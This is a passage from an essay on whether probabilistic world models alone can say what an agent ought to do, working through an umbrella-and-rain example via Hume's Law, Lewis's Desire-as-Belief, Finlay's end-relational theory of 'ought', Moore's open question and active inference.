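If the true probability is 30% and a flawless agent can handle goals of up to 43 steps, the error is at most 10 percentage points, so the recovered probability would lie between 20% and 40%.

The theorem assumes from the outset that goals are separate from world models, so it doesn't prove that they are. It does make the relation between them easier to see. The same agent, with the same model, will pursue whichever goal it receives, including goals that conflict with one another, so you can't tell from the model which goal it will receive next.

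### Putting Ann into the model

Someone who thinks a world model alone can tell an agent what it ought to do may reply that this model was too small. People are part of the world, so a complete model would cover Ann's psychology as well as the rain. It would include the fact that Ann dislikes getting wet, along with the −10.

This reply does get round the proof as it stands, because if the model describes Ann's utilities, reversing them changes one of the facts. But other people can use the enlarged model too. A rival who wants Ann to turn up soaked to a job interview can accept every probability in the model, and every number in its description of Ann, and work out that his best plan is to hide her umbrella. The model presumably covers his utilities as well, and Ben's. To work out what somebody ought to do, a person has to pick one set of utilities and apply a rule to it. Picking Ann's seems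 natural when the question is what Ann ought to do, and people who defend expected utility as an account of means and ends would say it is the only sensible choice, but that claim is part of their theory of "ought" rather than another fact about Ann.

The enlarged model does predict Ann's choice. It might give a 95% probability that she will carry the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers treat expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide, while classical economics often uses it to describe how they do decide. These two uses are easy to confuse when Ann does what she should.

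A prediction of what someone will do differs from advice about what he ought to do whenever he doesn't choose what his own utilities favor. Suppose Ben habitually copies Ann, so that when she takes an umbrella there is a 90% chance that he will too, even though by his own utilities he ought to leave it at home. If predicting his choice were the same as advising him, an adviser who foresaw this mistake would have to recommend it.

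In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) explains the difference by distinguishing two questions. A tennis player can ask whether she will lose a match, which she answers with evidence, such as how good her opponent is. She can also ask whether *to* lose it, which she answers with any reasons she sees for losing. Either way she ends up expecting to lose, but in the first case she has made a prediction and in the second she has decided to throw the match.

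To show that a prediction never turns into a decision, Hieronymi imagines a volunteer with a chip in her brain through which neuroscientists can control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her belief alone won't make her go. For her to go for a walk intentionally, the scientists must also make her decide to go. She will base that decision on something that seems to her to favour walking, and evidence that she is going to walk doesn't favour it.

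Many philosophers influenced by Kant have concluded that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints, and that someone making a decision has to ignore predictions about it. Hieronymi thinks this goes too far. In what she calls the happy cases, people predict that they will do what they also think they should. For example, a friend may be certain that you will adopt a child, and you may trust the friend enough to be certain too, although you haven't made up your mind. You don't have to forget the prediction to decide, and as you come to see the reasons for adopting, you may just think that your friend knows you well.

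Predictions about oneself can also be good premises. If Ann knows that she tends to leave umbrellas on the bus, she has a reason to take the cheap one. But she shouldn't treat her own choice as something to plan around, like the weather. Hieronymi's example of something to plan around is a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. Ann can plan around a 30% chance of rain in the same way, but whether she carries an umbrella still depends on what she decides, even if the model gives her choice a probability of 99%.

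Hieronymi takes a harder case from Stephen White. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will betray his friend's secret sooner or later, so he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do far more damage. He makes the same prediction about himself both times, but only the second Pierre seems to be doing his best. Hieronymi's explanation is that the first Pierre acts on the kind of reason he himself thinks is a poor one for betraying a friend. So even when people are right to consider a prediction about themselves in making a decision, what follows from it depends on what they value.

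Hieronymi's paper is about people making their own decisions, and she holds that nobody can ask "whether to" on another person's behalf. An adviser's question is slightly different, because it concerns the reasons for Ann to take the umbrella. A 30% chance of rain is evidence about the weather, and Ann can also properly consider it when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Hieronymi's argument rules out inferring "Ann ought to" from "Ann will", but it doesn't show, as a defender of Hume's Law might want, that other kinds of descriptive facts could never be enough to establish an "ought".

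### Replacing desires with beliefs

A more radical way to get preferences into a probabilistic model is to replace them with beliefs about what is good. If wanting to stay dry were just believing that staying dry is good, the probability of "staying dry is good" could serve as a utility. David Lewis formalized this idea in 1988 under the name Desire-as-Belief and argued that it fails. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) sets out his reasoning.

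Let $V(A)$ be how desirable an agent finds $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $C$ be her credences. The thesis is that for every $A$ there is a proposition $\hat{A}$, which we can read as "$A$ is good", such that

$$V(A) = C(\hat{A})$$

for every rational agent, however her credences change. In the decision theory that Lewis uses here, which is Jeffrey's, $V(A)$ is an average over the different ways in which $A$ might come true, weighted by how likely each is given $A$. Learning that $A$ is true therefore leaves $V(A)$ where it was. But after Ann learns $A$, her credence in $\hat{A}$ is $C(\hat{A} \mid A)$, and the thesis requires $V(A)$ to equal that too. So $C(\hat{A})$ and $C(\hat{A} \mid A)$ must always be the same.

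An agent's credence that an outcome is good can differ from her credence that it is good given that it occurs. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.7 that she will stay dry, and a credence of 0.5 that staying dry is good, whether or not she does. Then she hears something that affects only the case in which she gets wet, raising her credence that staying dry is good in that case to 0.8. Her overall credence that staying dry is good is now $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.59$, while her credence that it is good given that she stays dry is still 0.5. The thesis requires the strength of her desire to stay dry to equal both 0.59 and 0.5.

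Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out a loophole. Lewis assumed that "$A$ is good" is the same proposition for everybody and at all times. If its meaning depends on the agent's state of mind, it can change along with her credences, and the contradiction doesn't arise. Lewis had seen this possibility and thought it too easy a victory. *Desire Expectation Invariance*, a later paper on the same problem, reaches a similar result for theories on which goodness comes in many degrees. On these theories, desires can match expected goodness without violating Bayesian decision theory, as long as the contents of the propositions about value aren't fixed. Campbell, in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, rejects the proof, arguing that it relies on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false.

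So the proof may not be conclusive, but the loophole is not much help to someone who wants to get advice from probabilities alone. If "staying dry is good" means different things for Ann and Ben because they want different things, then the meaning of "good" depends on their preferences, and we need to know what each of them wants before we can say which proposition has the probability.

### Whether wants are natural facts

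So far, everyone has assumed that Ann's wants are ordinary facts that a model could describe. In the LessWrong post *‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality*, BobTheBob argues that they may not be. Physics and biology don't imply that a rock, a virus or a bacterium ought to do anything. Horseshoe crabs are far more complicated, but he doesn't see how complexity could introduce a goal where there was none, and he thinks the same applies to human beings as natural science describes them.

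His argument, applied to Ann, goes like this:

1. If Ann wants to stay dry, then, other things being equal, she ought to do what keeps her dry.
2. Suppose that wanting to stay dry is the same thing as being in a certain physical state of the brain.
3. Then being in that state implies that, other things being equal, she ought to do what keeps her dry.
4. But no physical state implies that anyone ought to do anything.

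BobTheBob concludes that the supposition in step 2 is false. He objects to the view that all facts are facts of natural science, not to theories of utility and rational choice.

A commenter questioned this because we easily find out what people want. If Bob says "I want to eat an apple", we become more confident that he wants one, and his saying it is a natural event. BobTheBob answered that we learn this only because we already take Bob to be a rational agent who speaks English and means what he says. This is true, but archaeologists also need background assumptions to learn from a pot, which is part of the natural world, so needing such assumptions doesn't show that preferences lie outside it.

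The same commenter later asked whether, on this view, two people could have physically identical brains although only one of them wanted an apple. BobTheBob called this the nub of the matter and didn't deny it. He compared wanting to pain, which some philosophers say can't be identical to any brain state because what is essential to pain is how it feels. The argument therefore implies that Ann could have an atom-for-atom duplicate who didn't mind the rain, and most people would sooner give up one of its premises than believe that.

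Step 4 is probably the weakest. "Being in brain state ABC implies that Ann ought to take an umbrella" sounds absurd, but the claim that a cup of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, suitably joined, must be a cup of water would have sounded just as odd before anyone knew chemistry. One commenter similarly noted that physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules because this works so well, even though it doesn't perfectly match how hot things feel. If someone found an equally successful account of wanting, the strangeness of step 3 would matter little.

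Other commenters thought that the first step used "ought" too loosely. They distinguished a "rational-ought", which is the same as the instrumental "ought", from a "moral-ought", which concerns what a person's goals should be. A robot can be programmed to seek light sources, and what it would have to do to succeed is not mysterious. BobTheBob replied that he had meant the rational kind all along. He held that an agent has goals only if something matters to it, and that a description of the robot's behaviour leaves this out.

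The reply that preferences come from outside the model doesn't depend on whether preferences are just brain states. Even if Ann's dislike of rain is just a state of her brain, the weather forecast doesn't include it, and her rival can know all about it without wanting her to stay dry.

### Deciding what is worth it

If the forecast doesn't supply the preferences, expected utility theory won't either. Carlsmith (2022) says so plainly in *On expected utility*, a series of four essays defending the theory. In the second essay, *On expected utility, part 2*, he describes someone who has grown a beautiful garden and wants to go for a walk. She has heard a rumour at the village pub that deer are in the area. If they come while she is out, they will eat the garden, but if she stays at home she can shoo them away.

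Suppose the garden is worth ten walks to her. A walk with the garden intact has a utility of 1, staying at home with the garden intact has 0.9, and a walk that ends with the garden lost has 0. Her cost-loss ratio is then one walk to ten, so she should go out if the chance of deer is below 10%. But the theory doesn't provide the figure of ten. If her answers to questions about walks and gardens are inconsistent, she has to revise them, and the theory doesn't determine which ones to change. Carlsmith concludes that in the end "you just have to decide."

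Some people object that such a theory can't guide action. Carlsmith replies that these critics, like everyone else, must either go for the walk or stay in. If a critic puts the chance of deer at 1% and goes out, her choice fits the theory only if she treats the garden as worth less than a hundred walks, even if she says that nobody can compare the two. A person can start by making her choices consistent, and the probabilities and utilities will follow from them.

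This is a good reply to the charge that the theory is useless, but it is also a concession, because on Carlsmith's account the theory constrains Ann's preferences without supplying them. She could dislike the rain half as much and be just as consistent.

### Outside the forecast, but not out of reach

Defenders of the argument from expected utility can accept nearly all of this. They never claimed that a forecast of rain contains Ann's feelings about getting wet. Their premises were the forecast *and* what she wants, and the second of these is usually easy to come by, because an adviser can ask her. One question is enough in the simple case: how likely would rain have to be before she would bother with an umbrella? Ann's answer is 20% and Ben's is 40%, and with today's forecast the adviser can tell each of them what to do. (Whether observers could work out these answers from behaviour alone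 is a separate problem.)

The adviser doesn't need to share their preferences, or have any view about how bad it is to get wet. She can even give advice before she has met either of them: "At 30%, take an umbrella if your cost-loss ratio is below 0.3." This advice depends on the rule of maximizing expected utility, but not on anybody's preferences, and each listener can supply their own ratio.

Carlsmith gives a more serious case of the same kind. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them for certain, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1% chance of survival under the safe option and a 1% chance under the risky one, so all of them would want the rescuer to take the risk. If she wants to help them, she hardly needs a theory of value to choose the risky option.

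So advice based on preferences need not be arbitrary or a matter of the adviser's taste just because those preferences lie outside the forecast. Ben can be wrong, by his own standards, about what he ought to do, and someone else can show him the arithmetic. The sign-reversal proof gives no reason to doubt this, because it compares people who want different things. It does show that the premises must include what the person wants.

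The defenders still need their rule and must explain why wanting an end and knowing the means should be enough for an "ought". Few people will ask for that explanation in the umbrella example, since there is nothing wrong with wanting to stay dry.

### Foolish and wicked ends

Suppose Ann wants to be soaked because she believes that rainwater cures colds. Her desire is foolish because it rests on a false belief, which a good world model would correct. As the philosopher Michael Smith explains, Hume thinks that when we call a desire unreasonable, we are only criticizing the beliefs that produced it. Collingridge (1984), in *Criticizing Preferences*, hopes that facts can do more than correct such beliefs. He rejects what he calls Hume's Rule on grounds of elementary logic, and looks for ways to assess some claims about what is preferable by examining how facts relate to preferences.

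The difficult cases involve no false belief. Ann might have weak lungs, know exactly what a soaking will do to her, and want one anyway. Her rival wants to hide her umbrella because he knows what will happen at the interview. Hiding it is the best thing he can do by his utilities, but ought he to do it?

A reader of BobTheBob's post raised a cruder version of this problem, objecting that if wants imply oughts, someone who wants to punch babies ought to punch them. BobTheBob replied that the phrase "other things being equal" handles such cases. It can do so only if the other things include the baby's interests or some moral rule, and then what a person wants is no longer enough to determine what he ought to do. The commenters who separated rational from moral oughts can say instead that the rival rationally ought to hide the umbrella but morally ought not to. That is consistent, but it leaves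 the rational "ought" rather weak, since a decent person could agree that it applied to him and ignore it.

Two of the commenters also disagreed about where justification stops. One thought that a designed mind with a built-in highest goal could take that goal as given, since it couldn't reason its way to a different one. The other answered that "it was hardwired into me" doesn't justify anything, and that people can sensibly ask whether the moral attitudes they inherited through evolution are right.

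Carlsmith mentions that moral realists believe the world supplies a "true utility function". If they are right, the rival is mistaken when he ranks a ruined interview above a successful one, just as he would be if he misread the forecast. But he could make that mistake even if he had the right probabilities for what will happen if he hides the umbrella and how Ann will feel.

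## The view that "ought" is itself a statement about probability

In *Oughts and ends*, Finlay argues that "ought" always means that something is more likely than its alternatives. Everyone discussed so far has instead assumed that Ann's "ought" is separate from the probabilities and that something has to connect them. On his view, "It ought to stay dry tomorrow" and "In order to stay dry, Ann ought to carry an umbrella" use the word in the same sense. The second sentence only adds a condition. It means that if Ann does stay dry, her carrying an umbrella is more likely than the alternatives.

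Finlay calls this the end-relational theory. An "end" here is any possible future outcome, whether or not anybody wants it. If the theory is right, getting from a world model to an instrumental "ought" requires no bridge principle, because the instrumental "ought" is already a statement about probability.

### "Must", "may" and "ought"

Several words related to "ought" also have two uses. Evers notes in *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language* that "Edward may go to his cell" can mean that the rules allow it or that the evidence leaves it open, and that "Edward has to go to his cell" is ambiguous in the same way. Many other languages have the same two uses, so this probably isn't an accident like the two meanings of "bank".

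Finlay looks for one meaning that covers both uses, beginning with "must". He follows a common account based on possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Something must be the case if it is true in every possible world that fits the relevant circumstances. He gives the example "In order to earn money, you must have a job." This sentence describes the possibilities, since it claims that you have a job in every such world where you earn money, but parents also say it to their children as advice. Finlay concludes that the advice doesn't require a second sense of "must". The opening clause adds the end of earning money to the relevant circumstances, and "must" keeps its ordinary meaning.

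He defines "may" and "ought" in the same way. Here $e$ is the end, $p$ is the act, and the circumstances stay fixed throughout:

| Statement | Definition | Example at 30% rain |
|---|---|---|
| In order that $e$, it must be that $p$ | $p$ is true in every possible world in which $e$ comes about | In order to keep her hands free, Ann must leave the umbrella at home |
| In order that $e$, it may be that $p$ | $p$ is true in at least one possible world in which $e$ comes about | In order to stay dry, Ann may leave the umbrella at home |
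| In order that $e$, it ought to be that $p$ | Given $e$, $p$ is more likely than any relevant alternative | In order to stay dry, Ann ought to carry the umbrella |

The relevant alternatives are normally the other things Ann could do. If we drop the end from the last definition, we get the predictive "ought", so "It ought to rain tomorrow" is true if rain is more likely than no rain. Finlay doesn't think that such sentences always make predictions, because people can sensibly say "It ought to have rained today, but it didn't." People who say this are reporting what was likely given some of the facts.

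None of these definitions mentions what anybody wants. Finlay's regular example is Max, a fugitive who ought to mingle with the crowd in order to evade arrest. This can be true even if Max has no wish to escape. (It is also one reason why Finlay denies that anyone can infer a plain "Max ought to mingle with the crowd" from the fact that Max wants to get away.)

### Why the definition starts from the end

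Finlay's definition of "ought" seems backwards. It uses the probability that Ann carried the umbrella given that she stays dry, whereas we would expect an adviser to ask how likely she is to stay dry if she carries it.

Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*, sets out two arguments for using the probability of the act given the end. First, "It ought to rain" means that rain is likely. In "Ann ought to carry the umbrella", the carrying is what ought to happen, so if "ought" has the same meaning in both sentences, the carrying must be what is likely. Second, this order makes "must" stronger than "ought", and "ought" stronger than "may". If Ann carries the umbrella in every possible world in which she stays dry, the probability that she carries it, given that she stays dry, is 1, and no alternative can be as probable.

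Finlay's definition also works when even the best means to an end is unlikely to achieve it. Suppose that in a violent storm Ann has a 20% chance of staying dry with an umbrella and a 5% chance without one. If we learn later that she stayed dry, we should think she probably had the umbrella, so the definition correctly implies that she ought to carry it in order to stay dry.

There is an obvious problem with reasoning backwards like this, which is that the answer depends on Ann's habits. Suppose she takes an umbrella on only one day in a hundred, whatever the forecast. At a 30% chance of rain, the probability that she carried it, given that she stayed dry, is then

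$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.7} \approx 0.014$$

It would follow that, in order to stay dry, she ought to leave it at home, simply because she usually does.

Finlay's solution, in *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it* (2009), is to leave the agent's habits out of the circumstances and treat each act as equally likely at the start. He calls this assumption "symmetry of choice". People who give advice normally treat the other person's decision as still open, so the assumption is less arbitrary than it may seem. He illustrates it with Jorja, a schoolgirl who can get out of school by feigning illness (which works 90% of the time) or tiredness (10%). You don't know which she will try. In the evening you learn that she managed to skip school, and you naturally say, "She probably feigned illness, then."

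With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' theorem gives, for any two acts $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}$$

So the act most likely given success is always the one that gives the best chance of success. Evers accepts this but still finds it odd to say that an adviser is talking about how likely the act is. Two statements can be true in exactly the same cases without meaning the same thing. That is a fair point about meaning, but it hardly affects what a world model can provide, because a model that gives either probability also gives the other.

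### Staying dry at 30% and at 1%

Imagine that Ann goes out twenty times when rain has a 30% chance, ten times with the umbrella and ten times without it. She can expect to stay dry on all ten walks with it and on seven of the walks without it. Of the seventeen dry walks, she carried the umbrella on ten. In general, if $r$ is the probability of rain,

$$P(\text{carry} \mid \text{dry}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

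Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, Ann is equally likely to carry her umbrella or leave it at home, and carrying it always keeps her dry. Given that she stays dry, the probability that she carried it is 1/1.7, or about 0.59, and the probability that she left it at home is about 0.41. On this view, because carrying it is the more probable of the two, Ann ought to carry the umbrella in order to stay dry.

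If the chance of rain is only 1%, the figure is 1/1.99, or about 0.503. The definition only requires carrying the umbrella to be more likely than leaving it, so Ann still ought to carry it in order to stay dry. The same is true if the chance of rain is one in a million. The two acts tie only when rain is impossible.

Finlay would accept this result. He says he can't conceive of an act that makes an end more likely than any alternative would, yet isn't what the agent ought to do for the sake of that end, unless her other ends interfere. At 1% they clearly interfere, because Ann loses 2 by carrying the umbrella whatever the weather, but only 0.1 on average by leaving it at home. But a separate "ought" applies to her wish for free hands. She never has her hands free when she carries the umbrella, so in order to keep them free she ought to leave it at home, whether the probability is 1%, 30%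 or 99%.

Both "oughts" are true at once, and neither implies which end should take priority. The numbers 0.59 and 0.503 don't help decide this, since they depend only on the chance of rain. They are the same for Ben, who should leave his umbrella at home when there is a 30% chance of rain, and would be the same for someone with a broken arm who could hardly hold an umbrella.

### Competing ends

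*Oughts and ends* raises a more dramatic version of the problem, in which Max could make certain that the police never arrest him by killing himself. Nobody would say that he ought to do this in order to escape. Finlay replies that people also consider their other ends when they judge a means to one end, and that in such cases their judgment is no longer purely instrumental. He also suggests that the speaker may have a more specific end in mind, such as evading arrest *unharmed*, or may not count suicide among the relevant alternatives.

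These replies work well enough for Max, but they don't help Ann much. We could exclude carrying the umbrella from the alternatives when the chance of rain is 1%, but only because we had already decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. Making the end more specific doesn't help either. If the end is to stay dry *with free hands*, carrying the umbrella can never achieve it, so to achieve it Ann must leave the umbrella at home even when the chance of rain is 99%.

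The standard account of "ought" in linguistics has a similar difficulty. Broome's *A Linguistic Turn in the Philosophy of Normativity?* outlines the account, on which "It ought to be that $p$" is true if $p$ holds in all the highest-ranked worlds that fit the circumstances. The context supplies the ranking, which may come from rules or from what somebody wants. Ann ranks worlds in which she stays dry with free hands highest, and she leaves the umbrella at home in all of them. If we rank worlds only by how much she likes them, she ought to leave it at home whenever there is any chance of a dry day. Linguists could instead rank worlds by the expected utility of what she does in them, but they would then be relying on expected utility to weigh the chance of rain against the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella.

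Finlay similarly suggests in a footnote that when a person has several ends, the judgment can be read as being about what she ought to do *in order that expected value is maximized*. With Ann's utilities, this gives the right answer at both 30% and 1%. But if the end is to maximize expected utility, it is certain that she carries the umbrella at 30%, so she not only ought to carry it but must. Finlay's comparison of probabilities adds nothing, because the calculation of expected utility already includes the chance of rain and the strength of her preferences.

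The answer also depends on exactly how we state this end. Suppose the end is instead that Ann makes the choice that turns out better. Carrying the umbrella turns out better if it rains, and leaving it at home turns out better if it doesn't. With a 30% chance of rain, the probability that she left it at home, given that she made the better choice, is 0.7, so Finlay's definition implies that she ought to leave it. The answer would be the same if the harm from a soaking were a thousand instead of ten.

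In his later paper, Finlay admits that speakers can be concerned with several ends at once, and that the theory would need to handle the resulting complications to be fully successful.

### "Ought" without an "in order that"

People often say "Ann ought to carry an umbrella" without mentioning any end. According to *Oughts and ends*, speakers always presuppose one, and the context usually makes clear which.

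Moral uses are harder to explain, because a speaker may insist that Ann ought to share her umbrella with a child whether or not she wants to. Finlay thinks the speaker still has an end in mind, perhaps that the child stays dry. It normally makes sense to leave an end unstated only if everyone present cares about it. By leaving this one unstated, the speaker talks as if Ann cares about it, and so demands that she care. Finlay compares this to a parent who says "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" as a demand, though the statement is usually false at the time.

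This works less well for things that we ought to do for their own sake. "Innocent people ought not to suffer" becomes "In order that innocent people not suffer, innocent people ought not to suffer." Finlay accepts that this is trivially true and says that people utter it to make a demand. In a review of Finlay's 2014 book *Confusion of Tongues*, Chrisman objects that the same treatment makes it true that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake, because given that he counts them, it is certain that he counts them. Chrisman suggests that Finlay could reply that this claim is true but we reject it because we don't share the preference it expresses. He isn't sure that this reply will work.

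The right reply for Finlay seems to be that what Ann's rival ought to do depends on the end. The rival ought to hide her umbrella if the end is that she arrives at her interview soaked, and ought to leave it alone if the end is that she is treated decently. Finlay can explain why most people would press the second claim on the rival, but he denies that there is a further sense, independent of all ends, in which the rival *really* ought to leave the umbrella alone.

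Many philosophers believe that there is such a sense, because people ask what they ought to do "all things considered". Finlay offers other ways to understand the phrase. The "things" may be circumstances instead of ends, so that this "ought" is about what is likely given all the facts. Or they may be a person's own ends, which she weighs for the sake of some further end. If Max hesitates between his freedom and his moral obligations, he may be trying to choose what he will regret least, or what will cause the least suffering to the people he loves. When two of a person's dearest ends conflict, she can even decide by her less important ones.

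Finlay tests this on Cepheus, the mythical king of Joppa, who must sacrifice either his kingdom or his daughter Andromeda. Finlay says that if Cepheus had no other ends, he could not sensibly ask which of the two he ought to choose, and accepts that many people will find this hard to believe. He thinks Cepheus could still ask what he *will* do, a different question that people need to be able to settle anyway when the considerations on both sides are equal and there is no right choice. If Ann had no ends except staying dry and keeping her hands free, Finlay would have to give her the same answer.

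### Acts that are hard to perform

Evers considers Finlay's theory a strong contender but finds a flaw in its symmetry of choice. Under this symmetry, Ann is equally likely to *choose* each act, even though some acts are much harder to carry out.

Suppose Ann can either run for a bus or use a leaky umbrella. Catching the bus would certainly keep her dry, but only one in ten people who run for it catch it. The umbrella gives her an 80% chance of staying dry. If she is equally likely to try either, the probability that she catches the bus and stays dry is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, and the probability that she uses the umbrella and stays dry is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Given that she is dry, she is much more likely to have used the umbrella, even though catching the bus is the surer way to stay dry.

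In correspondence with Evers, Finlay suggested changing the assumption so that Ann is equally likely to *perform* each act, not just to attempt it. Catching the bus then beats the umbrella by 0.5 to 0.4. Evers still worries about sentences such as "You ought to win the lottery", where the assumption is wildly false because hardly anyone who tries to win succeeds. He doesn't think this is a serious problem. Perhaps the sentence is false, and the speaker should say that you ought to *try* to win.

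The same distinction resolves the bus example. Ann can't choose to catch the bus, only to run for it. If she misses it, she walks without an umbrella and has a 70% chance of staying dry. Running therefore gives her a chance of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.73$, which is lower than the 0.8 she gets with the leaky umbrella, so to stay dry she ought to take the umbrella. Evers's objection does little to weaken the view as long as we describe the acts as things Ann can simply decide to do.

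### The weight of reasons

Evers's other objection is more fundamental. It seems that Ann ought to carry the umbrella if and only if her reasons for carrying it outweigh her reasons for leaving it at home. A theory of "ought" should explain this connection.

Finlay earlier defined a reason for an act as a fact that explains why the act is conducive to some end. Evers thinks the most natural account of a reason's weight, given this definition, is that a reason is stronger the higher it raises the probability of the end. This account works well for a single end, such as happiness. Returning a lost wallet may make someone happy because it accords with her principles, or because the owner may give her a reward. Acting on her principles nearly always makes her happy, but rewards are rare, so the first is the stronger reason.

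The account fails when an agent has two ends. The chance of rain gives Ann a reason to carry her umbrella, because carrying it raises the probability that she stays dry to 1. The umbrella also takes up a hand, which gives her a reason to leave it, because leaving it raises the probability that her hands are free to 1. If we measure the two reasons by these probabilities, they are equally strong whether the chance of rain is 1% or 90%. But the reason to leave the umbrella is obviously stronger at 1%, and the reason to carry it is obviously stronger at 90%.

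The natural response, which fits Finlay's view of deliberation, is to compare the two reasons by how much each promotes some further end. Evers replies that there may not be one. When morality conflicts with a person's own interests, it isn't clear what further end would decide between them. Even where there is a further end, the probabilities may not match the weights we intuitively give the reasons. He says the account leaves out the *importance* of each end. That might depend on the agent's preferences, but Finlay doesn't include preferences in his definition of "ought".

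In a later paper, *Weight for Stephen Finlay* (2013), Evers tries a theory of weight based on expected utility, and then a simpler one. Neither theory makes "Ann ought to carry the umbrella" logically entail that the balance of reasons favours carrying it. He now thinks this may be an acceptable drawback. In his thesis, Evers defends Finlay's account as the best theory of "ought" for anyone who doubts that there are objective facts about what people ought to do.

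Evers is a sympathetic critic. His objection matters because Finlay claims that his theory covers every legitimate use of "ought", and Ann's question on an ordinary morning is about two ends. The objection would matter less if Finlay claimed only to explain "ought" relative to one end at a time.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore's objection applies to every theory of this kind. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers attempts to define "good" as something else, such as "pleasant". Someone who understands both words can know that a thing is pleasant and still ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", the question would make no more sense than asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the same problem would arise for any definition of "good" in ordinary descriptive terms, and concluded that all such definitions fail. Evers observes that Moore could have made the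 same argument about "ought".

In the umbrella example, Ann accepts that the probability that she carried the umbrella is 0.59, given that she stays dry and that each act was equally likely at the start. Can she still sensibly ask whether she ought to carry it?

In *Oughts and ends*, Finlay answers that it depends on which "ought" Ann means. If she is asking whether she ought to carry the umbrella *in order to stay dry*, he thinks the question is closed, because she already knows that nothing else gives her a better chance. This kind of "ought" doesn't express approval. A detective can judge that one ought to use poison in order to murder without detection, while being entirely against murder. If Ann is asking whether she ought to carry the umbrella *at all*, the question is still open, but then she has changed the end or hasn't settled on one.

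This is a good reply for the instrumental "ought". At 1% it also explains why the advice sounds odd, since hearers naturally take other ends into account. It is less convincing for the plain "ought". Ann may insist that she isn't asking about any particular end, and Finlay concedes that most people don't take themselves to be talking about ends when they use the word, so he has to say that they are mistaken about what they mean. That is possible, since people often can't explain words they use perfectly well, but Moore would not have granted it.

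Moore's argument isn't decisive on its own. Finlay points out that a correct definition can be surprising, so a question can feel open without being open. But his view also requires that probability can be explained without using "ought", which is controversial. Chrisman notes that some philosophers define the probability of rain as the degree of belief that one *ought* to have in rain. If they are right, Finlay has defined one "ought" in terms of another, because the weather forecast already contains an "ought". Finlay thinks this reverses the order of explanation, and Evers agrees that people ought to be 30% confident of rain *because* rain has a 30% chance.

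### An "ought" for every end

If Finlay is right, a world model can by itself yield statements about what Ann ought to do. It needs only the probabilities of the outcomes given each act and the assumption that each act is equally likely at the start. This would answer Hume's question about how an "ought" could follow from an "is", at least for instrumental "oughts", because "ought" would be defined in terms of probability.

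But the same model yields an "ought" for every possible end. In order to stay dry, Ann ought to carry the umbrella, but in order to keep her hands free, or to get soaked, she ought to leave it at home. All three statements are true when the chance of rain is 30%, and they would be just as true of a walker with different tastes. The model could list them all without ranking them, and Ann would still have to decide which end mattered most to her that morning.

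## The view that preferences can be part of the predictive model

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. Its supporters think that Ann's ranking of her ends can itself take the form of probabilities. An agent has a probability distribution over the outcomes it "expects" and acts to bring them about. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. In the same way, Ann "expects" to be dry and takes an umbrella to make the expectation come true. If this is right, she doesn't need a separate list of utilities.

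The early papers made this claim boldly. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) had a simulated agent solve the mountain car problem, a standard test, and stressed that they didn't need reward, value or utility. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) summed up the idea as "value is evidence". *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) added that the value of a state is a consequence of behaviour, not its cause. On this view, we can call a state valuable because the agent spends more time in it than in others.

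Part of the motivation for this view is an objection to using utility to explain where an agent's preferences come from. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* argues that this explanation is circular, because theorists define a value function as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes.

Friston and his co-authors describe the agent's expectations as beliefs about the states it "should" occupy. This could be the predictive "should", as in "the bus should be here by now", or the one that guides action. Getting advice from a predictive model this way requires the two senses to be the same.

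### Writing Ann's utilities as probabilities

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show how to turn rewards into a target distribution, which we can call $g$. Each outcome gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$g(o) = \frac{\exp(u(o))}{\sum_{o'} \exp(u(o'))}$$

For Ann this gives:

| Outcome | Utility $u$ | $\exp(u)$ | Target $g$ | $\log g$ |
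|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, with her hands free | 0 | 1 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| Dry, with the umbrella | −2 | 0.135 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| Soaked | −10 | 0.000045 | 0.00004 | −10.127 |

The last column is just Ann's utilities with 0.127 subtracted from each. Subtracting the same number from every utility never changes which act is best, so expected $\log g$ ranks acts exactly as expected utility does. When rain has a 30% chance, carrying the umbrella scores −2.127, and leaving it at home scores

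$$0.7 \times (-0.127) + 0.3 \times (-10.127) = -3.127$$

Carrying wins by 1, just as it did by −2 to −3.

Levine points out that this works for any bounded utility function on observations, so preferences can be written as a distribution without losing anything. But doing so provides no new advice, because someone already had to know that a soaking lowers Ann's utility by 10 to work out that $g$ gives it a probability of 0.00004.

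### A bonus for uncertainty

Supporters of active inference usually choose the act with the lowest *expected free energy*, rather than ranking acts by expected $\log g$ alone. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) defines expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would remain even if it knew the state of the world, and novelty is how much it expects to learn about how the world works. Ann can tell at once whether she is soaked, and she already knows how umbrellas work, so only risk matters here.

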